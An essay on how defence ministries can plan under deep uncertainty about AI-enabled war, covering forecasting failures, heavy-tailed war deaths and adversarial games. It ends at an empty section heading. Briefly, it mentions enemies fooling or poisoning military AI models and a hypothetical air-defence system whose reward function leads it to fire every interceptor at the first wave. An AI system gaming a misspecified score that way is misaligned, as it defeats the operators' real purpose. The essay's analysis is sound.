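# Planning under deep uncertainty about the outcomes of AI-enabled conflict

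## What planners must decide and what makes the uncertainty deep

Defence planners decide, years ahead, which weapons a country will buy, how its forces will train to fight and what its leaders will do in a crisis. They do this without knowing which wars will come or how they will go. AI-enabled conflict makes their work harder. This is armed conflict, including cyber operations, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems materially affect sensing, targeting, planning, command or weapons. It includes a war in which software picks out vehicles in drone footage for a gunner, even if a person fires every shot, but not one in which AI is used only to schedule medical appointments. For cases in between, a workable test is whether the fighting would have gone noticeably differently without the AI system.

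In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a defence ministry must choose this year the air defences it will rely on in a war that might come in ten years. By then, an attacker may be able to send hundreds of cheap drones at once, with onboard AI that lets them find targets and continue the attack when the defender jams their radio link. Or jamming, decoys and the defender's own software may keep such attacks a nuisance, leaving aircraft and long-range missiles as the main threat. Every long-range interceptor the ministry buys leaves less money for guns, jammers and large numbers of cheap interceptors. If factories and crews take years to build up, the ministry cannot wait to see which threat develops.

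The ministry can do more than choose between weapons. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (Davis, 2012) lists seven broad ways of dealing with uncertainty. (RAND is an American non-profit research institution with a long history of defence work.) The ministry could defer the decision until it knows more, or pay for trials and intelligence. It could plan against a worse threat than it expects, or pay for flexibility as insurance. It could also work to make the war less likely through alliances. Each option has drawbacks, and deferral would do the most harm if the drones turn out to work.

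Decision analysts separate what the ministry chooses from what it does not. A *state* is one way the world might turn out that the planner cannot directly choose, such as "massed drone attacks get through" or "massed drone attacks mostly fail." A *scenario* is a described course of events that leads to a state. For example, an enemy blockades a port and sends drones in waves for three nights, and on the third night the defender runs out of interceptors. Usage varies. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines a scenario as a state of the world together with the strategy someone adopts to meet it. Davis reserves the word for a complete set of assumptions, including warning time, force sizes, weather and the model of combat. He treats "war with North Korea" as only a name covering an infinite number of variations.

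Planners care about who wins, how long the war lasts, what each side loses and whether the fighting escalates to new weapons or new countries. The state of the drone contest does not by itself determine these outcomes, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. A defence that stops nine drones in ten may still lose an airfield to the tenth, and a country can win a war but suffer losses its people would never have agreed to. The length of the war determines how many interceptors planners need to buy. Escalation is harder to account for in the purchase, because good air defences may reduce the pressure on leaders to retaliate, or may lead the enemy to open the war by striking the radars.

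### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual starting point is the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which, as Rakow (2023) observes in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, is commonly credited to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed using *risk* for measurable uncertainty, where the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases is known, and *uncertainty* for the unmeasurable kind. He allowed that the measurement could come from calculation or from counting past cases. We can calculate that a perfect die has a one in six chance of landing on six without throwing it. An insurer can't work out from first principles how many buildings will burn next year, but can look up how many burned before.

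Counting yields a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in a class of comparable past cases. If 30 of 10,000 warehouses burned last year, the base rate is 0.3 per cent, and an insurer that covers them all can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A base rate can mislead when the cases are not comparable. Knight repeats a textbook warning about American soldiers in the Philippines, whose death rate was lower than that of the United States as a whole. This was not evidence of a healthy climate, because the general population mixes ages and occupations with very different death rates. A planner who counts drone raids can make the same mistake. If 10 of 40 past raids had hit their targets, the 25 per cent rate would describe those drones against those defences, but the ministry is buying defences against drones that do not exist yet.

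Knight wrote that people rely on estimates when there is no valid class of cases to count. In his example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory makes some calculations, but his situation is too close to unique for a table of past factory extensions to guide him. Knight thought cases vary by degree, from a well-sorted group of fire risks to a wholly unique judgement, and he doubted that either extreme occurs in practice.

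He also saw a partial way round the missing class, which was to group one person's judgements across many different situations and count how often that person is right. Forecasting researchers now measure something close to this, called *calibration*, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says "20 per cent" on fifty occasions is well calibrated if about ten of the events occur. Only a record of many forecasts can show this, because the outcome of one war neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 20 per cent.

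War was a standard example of unmeasurable uncertainty long before AI. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) treated roulette, life expectancy and even the weather as tractable, but wrote of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." He added that people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had properly summed the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability.

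Knight conceded that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty can be measured makes no difference to what people do, because the person deciding turns the opinion into a fraction and acts on it either way. That is a fair argument for the ministry putting a number on the drone question and proceeding. But he added that people rarely treat a decision as fully isolated, since a gain elsewhere may offset a loss. The exception he named was a decision with one's whole fortune or life at stake. A major war comes close to that exception, because a defeated state may not be able to average its loss with later wars the way an insurer averages a bad year with good ones.

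Deep uncertainty is a broader idea than Knight's. Lempert and colleagues define it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

- the right conceptual model, meaning how the main driving forces act on one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables, meaning the values each might take and the chance of each value;
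- how to value the possible outcomes.

Davis gives nearly the same list for national security and contrasts it with *normal* uncertainty, where analysts understand the phenomenon and know how to value the results. They can then calculate odds, as in poker, vary one input at a time, or use subjective probabilities if these have a sound basis. He writes that "we do not know with confidence" and leaves out the clause about disagreement. RAND's current web page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps that clause and applies it to "experts or stakeholders".

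Two advisers may each be quite sure about the future of drone warfare but hold opposite views, which leaves the minister who has to choose between them deeply uncertain. Disagreement over values is even harder to resolve. If two allies disagree about how many lives a piece of territory is worth, no trial or intelligence report can settle the question.

Davis collects five meanings of "risk", so the word needs some care in defence documents. In ordinary English, and in his own usage, risk is the potential for harm and depends on both likelihood and consequences. But officials in the US Department of Defense sometimes say they are accepting more risk in programme B when they move money from it to programme A, even if nobody has estimated a probability.

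### A die, an artillery duel and a war

For a die, all three parts of the definition are settled. The model is a cube with equal faces, each face has a probability of one in six, and the players agreed on the stakes before the throw.

An artillery duel is messier but still tractable. *Stochastic Duels*, a paper of 1963 in the journal *Operations Research*, treats two contestants who fire at each other until one is killed. The time between rounds is random but follows a known distribution, and each round has a known, fixed chance of killing. From those inputs follows the probability that a given side wins. The answer is short if a contestant's chance of firing in the next second stays the same however long ago the last round went off. Let *r* be a side's average rounds per minute and *p* its chance of a kill with each round. Its lethal rounds then arrive at an average rate of *r* × *p*, and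 the duel goes to whichever side's lethal round comes first:

P(A wins) = r_A p_A / (r_A p_A + r_B p_B)

Suppose A fires four rounds a minute, each with a 5 per cent chance of a kill, and B fires two a minute, each with a 15 per cent chance. Their kill rates are 0.2 and 0.3 a minute, so A wins 40 per cent of duels. If A speeds up to six rounds a minute, the duel is even. These numbers are invented, but a commander with real ones could compare a faster loader with a better sight and defend the result.

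Gunners have measurements for much of this. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) instructs them to measure the speed at which shells leave the barrel, compare it with the standard in the firing table and correct for the difference. New guns of one model, firing the same lot of ammunition, may differ by four metres per second. Some scatter from round to round remains and, according to the manual, cannot be corrected, but its distribution is known. Wood's *Range Probability Curve*, a 1996 figure from Fort Sill, the Army's artillery base, plots the range errors of rounds fired with the same data as a normal distribution, or bell curve. It places all of them within 5.8 probable errors of the mean, where one probable error is the distance that half the rounds exceed. The kill probability also depends on the target's size and cover.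 The duel formula holds only while *p* stays fixed, so the model has to be rebuilt if the enemy moves his guns after every shot.

Planners do not know which model describes a war between AI-equipped forces. The damage from a massed drone attack might grow in proportion to the number of drones, or it might stay low until the defender's interceptors run out and then jump. Numbers might also matter less than which side rewrites its software faster after each raid. A defence ministry would want better interceptors under the first model, more interceptors under the second and more programmers under the third. Planners also have no base rate for estimating probabilities, because no past war was fought between forces like those both sides will have in ten years. Values may differ too, since a front-line ally and a distant one could reasonably rank a long war, a lost province and a higher chance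 of nuclear use in different orders.

Some parts of an AI-enabled war carry ordinary risk that testing can measure. For example, engineers can fire an interceptor at target drones a hundred times and report how often it hits. The deep uncertainty comes from how these parts will work together when an enemy is trying to break them.

Deep uncertainty about how a conflict will unfold can arise without AI. Robert Lempert, lead author of the 2003 definition, came to RAND in the mid-1980s, during an argument over whether large military simulations were useful. In Scientia's *Robert Lempert* (2018), he recalls an exchange from 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falklands from Argentina. Sceptics told the model builders that they knew both forces in detail and had a month to run their models, and asked them how the battle would unfold. The builders declined, saying the models were only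 for "insight". This single anecdote shows modellers unwilling to commit to a forecast even with good data and a clear question, but it does not show how accurate a forecast would have been. Lempert was also retelling it long afterwards, having built his career on alternatives to prediction.

### Planning by probability or by possibility

Probabilistic planning means choosing between options by weighting each possible outcome by its estimated probability. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, describe it as the usual practice of security and intelligence experts until recently. Planners list scenarios for each option, estimate how likely and how damaging each would be, rank the options and act to reduce the potential loss. The air-defence ministry would estimate the probability that massed drone attacks will work, use it to calculate the expected loss under each purchase,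 and buy the option with the lowest expected loss. The method is attractive because it lets ministers compare costs and benefits on one scale. It assumes that probability distributions can express the uncertainty in question, which Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, calls a strong and sometimes controversial assumption.

Possibilistic planning means asking what could happen and how bad it would be, without relying on estimated probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson take the term from the sociologist Lee Clarke. The same ministry would describe drones disabling every radar on the coast in one night, and ask what the country would need in its depots to keep fighting the next morning. The approach suits events whose odds are unknown or so small that people treat them as zero, though vivid scenarios also distort judgement.

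Montgomery and Nelson, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, posed the choice between the two for AI-based conflict. They held that the probabilities of its different outcomes are "nearly impossible to calculate", partly because the rate of technical progress is hard to determine and AI hardware and software develop together in unpredictable ways. They are right about calculation, since a planner can neither derive the odds of such a war, as with a die, nor read them from a table, as with fires. But their paper also describes possibilistic thinking as "accepting that probabilities are not estimable", which is a much larger claim. Knight's manufacturer estimated his chances even though he could not calculate them.

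Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that commonly used prediction-based methods can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. Lempert proposes relying less on estimates and looking for options that perform acceptably across a wide range of states of the world. How far a ministry should follow this approach depends on how reliable its estimates are, which can be checked against the record of past war forecasts.

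## How well the outcomes of wars have been predicted

Whether a war will start, who will win, how long it will last and how many people it will kill are separate questions, and predicting one correctly does not ensure predicting the others correctly. American and British intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but some American officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days (Renz, 2023, *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*).

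### Picking the winner from material strength

Political scientists usually measure a country's power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages the country's shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, population, urban population, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. In a dispute between two countries, the *capability ratio* is one side's score divided by the sum of both scores. If country A holds 6 per cent of the world's capabilities and country B holds 2 per cent, A's ratio is 0.75.

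Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. These disputes are confrontations between states that range from a threat of force to full-scale war, and many end with no winner. If 60 of 100 past disputes had ended in stalemate, a forecaster who knew nothing about the two countries could give every dispute a 60 per cent chance of stalemate, and a measure of power would be useful only if it improved on that forecast.

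Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a replacement for the CINC ratio, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same data. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that they fed the components of CINC separately into an "ensemble" learner, which combines the predictions of several statistical models. This allows steel, for instance, to count heavily in one kind of match-up and hardly at all in another, whereas CINC always gives its six components equal weight. Carroll and Kenkel report that their score predicts dispute outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio does.

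Material data therefore contain more information about who will win than the usual ratio captures. But an improvement ten times as large as a barely visible one may still be modest, and a defence ministry would struggle to use it. The score is based on national totals, which give little information about where the fighting will happen or what each side plans to do. Most of the disputes used to develop the score were also far smaller than the wars for which a ministry buys air defences.

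### The Gulf in 1991 and Ukraine in 2022

Shortly before an American-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces in January 1991, several analysts published estimates of American casualties. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a mathematical model of attrition to forecast that between roughly 3,300 and 16,000 Americans would be killed or wounded. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, expected 45,000 casualties, including 10,000 dead. Combat killed 148 Americans and wounded 467. Epstein's lowest figure was more than five times the actual total, and the Center's was more than seventy times the total.

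The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the outcome of a battle depends mainly on how forces are used, including whether troops disperse, take cover, suppress the enemy's fire while they move, and keep reserves in depth. An army that does these things badly suffers far more from modern weapons than one that does them well. In the 1991 Gulf War, many Iraqi crews had parked their tanks behind loose sand piled on the surface, which marked their positions and did little to stop a shell, and outposts often failed to warn them of an attack. American crews could see them through thermal sights at ranges where the Iraqis could not see the Americans. Biddle supported his argument with computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, in which American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis were properly dug in or the Americans lacked thermal sights.

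The high estimates were not foolish, because Iraq had a very large army with eight years of experience fighting Iran. If Biddle is right, the forecasters needed to know how two factors would combine, and a count of tanks showed neither. But simulations run after the war can only show that his explanation is consistent with one battle, not that anyone could have used it to forecast the result.

In 2022 the experts erred in the other direction by expecting the stronger side to win easily. Cohen and O'Brien (2024) examined 181 published analyses, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media outlets, for *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They report that one analyst claimed Russia could devastate Ukraine's forces in the east in less than an hour and that the war could be "basically over in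 a day or so". They also quote a CSIS forecast from November 2021 that Russian units would overrun Kyiv in hours. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King recalled being told that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Ukrainian forces instead drove the Russians back from Kyiv after a few weeks, and the war was in its third year when the study appeared.

Cohen and O'Brien found no clearly accepted method behind these forecasts. Analysts drew on numbers, quality of equipment, doctrine, combat experience, and politics, often without explaining how they combined them. They could have caught some of the mistakes with arithmetic. Russia had about 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, an advantage of more than four to one, but one of the most detailed prewar calculations put 150,000 to 175,000 Russian troops near the border, with at most 100,000 in the strike force.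 Ukraine's army alone had about 150,000. Analysts also wrote little about Russian logistics or corruption, and major think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's perspective.

Several writers had the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 in mind when they assessed Russia's chances in Ukraine. *The Economist* suggested that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad. Cohen and O'Brien call this a poor analogy, because Russia could not coordinate air attacks as the United States had and was not facing an army weakened by years of sanctions. In the foreword to their study, the historian Hew Strachan argues that analysts had projected onto Russia the American doctrine of "shock and awe", which aims to overwhelm an enemy in the first days, mostly from the air.

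According to Cohen and O'Brien, between 10 and 20 people dominated the field and cited and supported one another, so the 181 analyses should not be treated as independent forecasts. A minister who heard the same view from a newspaper, a think tank and an intelligence briefing could easily have thought that each had reached it separately.

Renz disputes that there was a consensus. She looks only at people with a record of research on the Russian military, leaving out journalists and occasional commentators. None of those she cites as commenting before the invasion confidently predicted victory within days or weeks. Many warned about logistics, morale, command and the cost of occupying Ukraine. She also points out that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, doubted until January 2022 that Russia would attempt a full invasion. Its analysts thought the costs would be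 too high, but they misjudged how the Kremlin would see them.

The disagreement is partly about whom to count and partly about how to read what they wrote. Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, is cited on both sides. Strachan's foreword, excerpted in NIPP's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), cites an article Kofman co-wrote, which argued that Ukraine's size made an effective defence impractical. Renz quotes Kofman's warning that it is hard to predict how an operation will end after the first move. Someone can believe both, but neither statement came with a probability, so nobody can work out afterwards how wrong the forecast was.

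Even if the forecasters had stated a probability, a single war could not have shown whether it was right. Some defenders of the prewar estimates argue that they nearly came true. Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, less than 10 kilometres from Kyiv, on the first day, and a quicker success there might have opened the way into the capital. In the excerpts that NIPP reprints, Cohen and O'Brien reply that a column driving into a hostile city full of armed defenders might have fared no better than Russian troops did in Mariupol, and that luck could equally have favoured Ukraine. Neither side can prove its version of what would have happened. The stronger criticism is that the forecasts were too certain, because anyone who really believed that war is unpredictable should have sounded less sure beforehand.

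Analysts of the Russian military also blamed Moscow's plan. CNAS (2022), a page from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, reports a discussion in which several of them described an invasion plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises, and even the basic principle of having a single commander. Cohen and O'Brien answer that even with a better plan, Russia would still have had supply problems and its columns would still have been exposed to ambush. The analysts' explanation also reveals a problem with their forecasting method, because they cannot predict what an army will do by carefully studying its doctrine if its leaders may ignore it.

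*Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022) notes that Cohen and O'Brien had been prominent critics of these analysts since the spring of 2022. They also chose to study a known failure, so their evidence shows how a confident forecast went wrong but not how often such forecasts do. Planners can't simply correct for a known bias either, because mistaken predictions about recent wars have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic, according to World Politics Review. A planner who halved every casualty estimate after 1991 would have expected far too few casualties in the next long war.

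### Why averages from past wars are unstable

Deaths are even harder to forecast because war sizes are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large wars are rare but account for most of the deaths. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the sizes of those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law. Under a power law, multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the frequency by another fixed factor. By his estimates, a war a hundred times larger is roughly a tenth as common.

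A simplified version shows what this does to an average. Suppose every war kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills at least *x* is

P(deaths ≥ x) = √(1,000 / x)

Half of all wars then kill fewer than 4,000 people. But in a record of *n* wars, we should expect about one to kill at least 1,000 × *n*² people, which adds at least 1,000 × *n* to the average number of deaths per war.

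| Wars on record | Size that about one war will reach | What that war alone adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 deaths | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 million deaths | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion deaths | 1 million |

The average of many throws of a die settles near 3.5, but the average size of wars keeps growing as the record gets longer, because longer records tend to include larger wars. An estimate based on only the first ten wars could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred even if every count were correct. The median, 4,000, is much more stable, but a planner can't use it to calculate expected loss, which depends on the average.

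The formula must fail at some size, since a war cannot kill more people than exist. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb used data on about two thousand years of conflicts and treated world population as an upper limit. This limit makes the true average finite, and they estimated it from the shape of the distribution's tail. For the largest conflicts, their estimate was considerably higher than the average of those on record, so the worst war so far is a poor guide to how bad a war could be.

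Scholars disagree about whether the pattern has changed. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that violence has declined over the long run, and the absence of war between great powers since 1945 seems to support him. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the timing of very large conflicts. Clauset calculated that the relatively peaceful period since the Second World War would have to last about another century before chance could be ruled out as the explanation. But in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely around 1950. They also used 95 interstate wars, but modelled the whole range of sizes as well as the extreme tail.

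For planners, the dispute is about which past wars to include in the base rate. Including nineteenth-century wars and the two world wars overstates the danger if the shift was real, but excluding them discards most of the important evidence if it was luck. Ancient death tolls are also unreliable, though Cirillo and Taleb tested how much errors in them would affect their results. None of these studies gives a ministry a dependable estimate of deaths in its next war.

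### An enemy is not a die

An enemy can observe a planner's choice and respond to it, so the probability of an outcome in war, unlike that of a dice roll, depends partly on what the planner chooses.

Suppose a ministry has one air-defence battery and two approaches to cover. In the past, 70 per cent of raids came from the north and 30 per cent from the south. A raid gets through 20 per cent of the time against the battery and 80 per cent of the time without it. If the enemy behaved like a die, placing the battery in the north would let through

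0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%

of raids, while placing it in the south would let through 62 per cent. The north looks like an easy choice. But once the enemy finds the battery, he sends every raid from the south, and 80 per cent get through. The 70 per cent figure was a correct count of past raids. It described an enemy who had not yet seen the new defences.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers a partial remedy. If the battery is mobile, the ministry can choose its position by a secret coin toss before each raid. Half the raids will then get through, whichever route they take. That is worse than the 38 per cent the ministry had hoped for, but the enemy cannot raise that share by switching routes. The method depends on knowing every option and roughly how each would work. It does not cover an enemy who attacks from the sea, or who jams the battery's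 radar with equipment nobody has tested.

Strachan observes that states often try to match each other's forces in peacetime, but in war they look for differences they can exploit. Prewar comparisons of each side's tanks may therefore measure strength in a kind of battle that neither side intends to fight. Analysts of Ukraine mostly expected a conventional defeat, perhaps followed by an insurgency. Ukraine had instead prepared to fight conventionally and irregularly at the same time, with territorial defence units and sabotage teams working alongside its regular army. Renz notes that the methods Russia used successfully in Crimea in 2014, where Ukraine hardly resisted, were largely irrelevant in 2022.

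Assessing an army is therefore a different task from predicting a war. Renz quotes a 2007 essay by Biddle, who warned that treating military power as a property of one country, separate from its enemies, leaves out half the problem. Even with excellent intelligence on an opponent's drones, a ministry would not know how well they would perform against defences that the opponent has years to study. AI may shorten the time an enemy needs to adapt, but this difficulty existed long before AI.

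Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine reduced Western military support before the invasion, on the grounds that weapons would arrive too late to matter. If so, the forecast made a Russian victory more likely. Renz rightly considers this difficult to verify in hindsight, since nobody can observe how the war would have gone if the weapons had arrived earlier. Still, a ministry that acts on a forecast should check whether the forecast took that action into account.

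### What base rates and short-range forecasts can still do

Some forecasts are still useful. A country with heavy fighting this month is far more likely than a country at peace to have fighting next month. VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses such regularities. Its researchers invited teams to forecast changes in deaths from armed conflicts involving governments in Africa for each month from October 2020 to March 2021. The teams had to submit their forecasts before the events, so they could not adjust a model until it fitted a known result.

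Paola Vesco and colleagues reported in *United They Stand* (2022) that combining the teams' models produced better forecasts than the average individual model. This suggests that the models drew on different pieces of real information. Individual models were harder to judge because most places see no change from one month to the next, so a forecast of "no change" everywhere scores well on average error while missing every escalation. The organisers therefore also used a measure that penalised forecasts for getting the direction of change wrong. The period included the outbreak of war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, which a forecast of "no change" would have missed.

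Teams in a second VIEWS competition, launched in 2023, forecast a full probability distribution of deaths instead of a single number. A team could say that a country would probably see almost no deaths the next month but had a small chance of thousands. The scoring rewards forecasts that put more probability close to the actual death toll and penalises misplaced confidence. Forecasting a distribution suits heavy-tailed outcomes much better, because a single best guess leaves out the rare disaster that planners most need to prepare for.

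A ministry could reasonably use forecasts of this kind to decide where to send observers next month, or how much ammunition an ally already at war will need by the spring. These forecasts look months ahead, mostly cover conflicts whose participants and weapons are already known, and are scored every month. A ministry choosing air defences for a war ten years away has none of these advantages. It can still use base rates to check whether a confident adviser's claim is unusual, and Carroll and Kenkel's score shows that material data help somewhat to predict who wins. But the forecasting record doesn't justify basing the whole purchase on one estimate of how the war will go.

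## What AI adds to the difficulty

Most of the failed forecasts about the Gulf and Ukraine concerned tanks, aircraft and infantry, which analysts had studied for decades. A ministry buying air defences for a war ten years away must also judge software that nobody has written yet. AI worsens five problems that earlier weapons also raised. It improves faster than governments buy weapons, and armies differ in how well they put it to use. AI systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions or when an enemy sets out to deceive them. Two automated forces may react to each other in ways neither side has tested. And rivals cannot easily see how good each other's software is, so each may overrate its chances of winning.

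### AI changes faster than weapons programmes

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasts of advanced AI (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. If the ministry's air-defence programme took ten years from contract to full service, five successive generations of tests would go out of date at that pace. In the first year, the ministry might contract for protection against drones that fly on towards a fixed point when jammed, but by delivery, drones might choose new targets for themselves.

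Expectations about AI have also shifted quickly. The review deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a large 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2060. In 2023 it was 2047, a shift of 13 years, which is longer than the ministry's whole programme. Central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues caution that all these methods are immature, because forecasters have hardly any resolved forecasts to check their calibration against.

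Experts also disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Differing definitions explain part of such gaps, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

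*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, describes an extreme scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old pace. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and deter an attack only if an enemy cannot find them. Before the last of the twelve first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

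This is a thought experiment from a company that sells AI, and the paper also presents the opposing view. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Two sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, argue that AI might slow science if it lets researchers keep making good predictions from wrong theories. A planner who can't tell which of them is right doesn't know how fast the threat will develop, let alone what form it will take. The ministry can protect itself to some extent by buying radars and launchers that accept new software, but software updates can't extend an interceptor's range or replace used stock.

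### The same software can produce unequal armies

A defense ministry that knew exactly which AI model its enemy had would still not know how dangerous that enemy was. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared a force that cannot assimilate AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

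According to a Georgia Tech summary, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) divides a decision into four components: data about the situation, a prediction that interprets the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, but both may be lacking in war. An online shop can learn from millions of sales that resemble the next one, while an army at peace has little data on the enemy it will fight. The shop also has a clear goal, which is profit. An air-defence commander may have to choose between protecting a power station and saving interceptors for the next night, and he cannot work out which matters more from radar data, however much he has.

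Suppose two armies buy the same detection model, and in both it spots 90 per cent of incoming drones. The first army's well-trained crews act in time on 90 per cent of the alerts, so they engage 81 per cent of the drones. The second army's crews are tired of false alarms and act on only half the alerts, so they engage 45 per cent. A spy who stole the model could not tell from it how either army's crews would respond to alerts. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* describes human tendencies to both mistrust and overtrust machines. A crew that trusted every alert might use up its interceptors on birds or shoot down one of its own aircraft.

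Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, and data and judgement to become targets. An enemy who cannot match a model might corrupt the recordings the model learns from. James Fearon, a political scientist, adds in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a brilliant AI-generated idea for a drone swarm would still need factories and thousands of small decisions about production and use, made by people with conflicting interests. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country well prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform the one that developed the best systems first.

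### Performance falls when conditions change or an enemy deceives

A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, so a detection model that has learned to recognise drones by the sound of one kind of propeller may miss a drone with another kind. Testing it on more recordings of the same propeller would not reveal the weakness. Simulations can fill gaps in the data, but *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues of automated planning for air missions, warns that designers must balance a simulation's speed against how well its results carry over to the real world. It also cautions that the reward function, the score a learning system is trained to maximise, can drastically change the system's behaviour in unexpected ways. If the score counted only drones shot down, the software might learn to fire every interceptor at the first wave.

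An enemy, unlike weather or new propellers, aims at a model's weak points. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) describes AI's main military use in the short to medium term as "find and fool". Machine learning is better and faster than people at picking objects out of a cluttered background, but people can fool it.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that nobody can count on computers, however powerful, to lift the "fog of war", meaning commanders' uncertainty about what is happening around them. His argument challenges many strategists' worry that sensors and AI will soon let one nuclear power find and destroy all of another's mobile missiles and submarines. Lin (2025) sets out Geist's reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

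One difficulty is that some of the data may be false, because sensors break and enemies plant disinformation. To interpret doubtful reports, an analyst needs a theory about which ones to ignore. The analyst can't derive that theory from the reports, and any further data that might help to build it would be just as doubtful.

The rest of the argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it grows. Suppose a sensor network has found several objects, each of which may be a real missile launcher or a decoy. Twenty objects allow about a million combinations, 40 allow about a trillion, and 60 allow more than a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would finish 20 objects in a thousandth of a second, 40 in about 18 minutes, and 60 in about 36 years. Doubling its speed would let it handle only one more object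 in the same time.

Lin notes limits to Geist's argument. The result from complexity theory applies to the worst cases, and a commander may only ever meet average ones. Real software also takes shortcuts instead of checking every combination, and an approximate answer may be good enough and need far less computing if the designers' assumptions about the problem are right. These objections are reasonable for a search of open country but weaker against an opponent who works to create the hard cases and break the assumptions.

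Lin thinks the opponent's response is vital and that most analysts leave it out. When radar exposed bombers, for example, air forces flew low, jammed the radar and dropped strips of reflective material called chaff. The hiding side knows its own equipment and can test decoys and jammers on its own simulators, while the searching side must plan without knowing what it will meet. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the hiding side, in which case it could make war more uncertain. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI for deception as well as for mass.

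Even a far more capable computer could not work out some things. Geist and Alvin Moon discuss limits set by physics and computational complexity in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon draws on Geist and Moon's work and adds randomness as another limit. If a general chooses his route of attack by privately tossing a coin, no machine can know the choice before he gives the order. Fearon also doubts that any AI could predict whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe.

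### Two automated forces can react to each other

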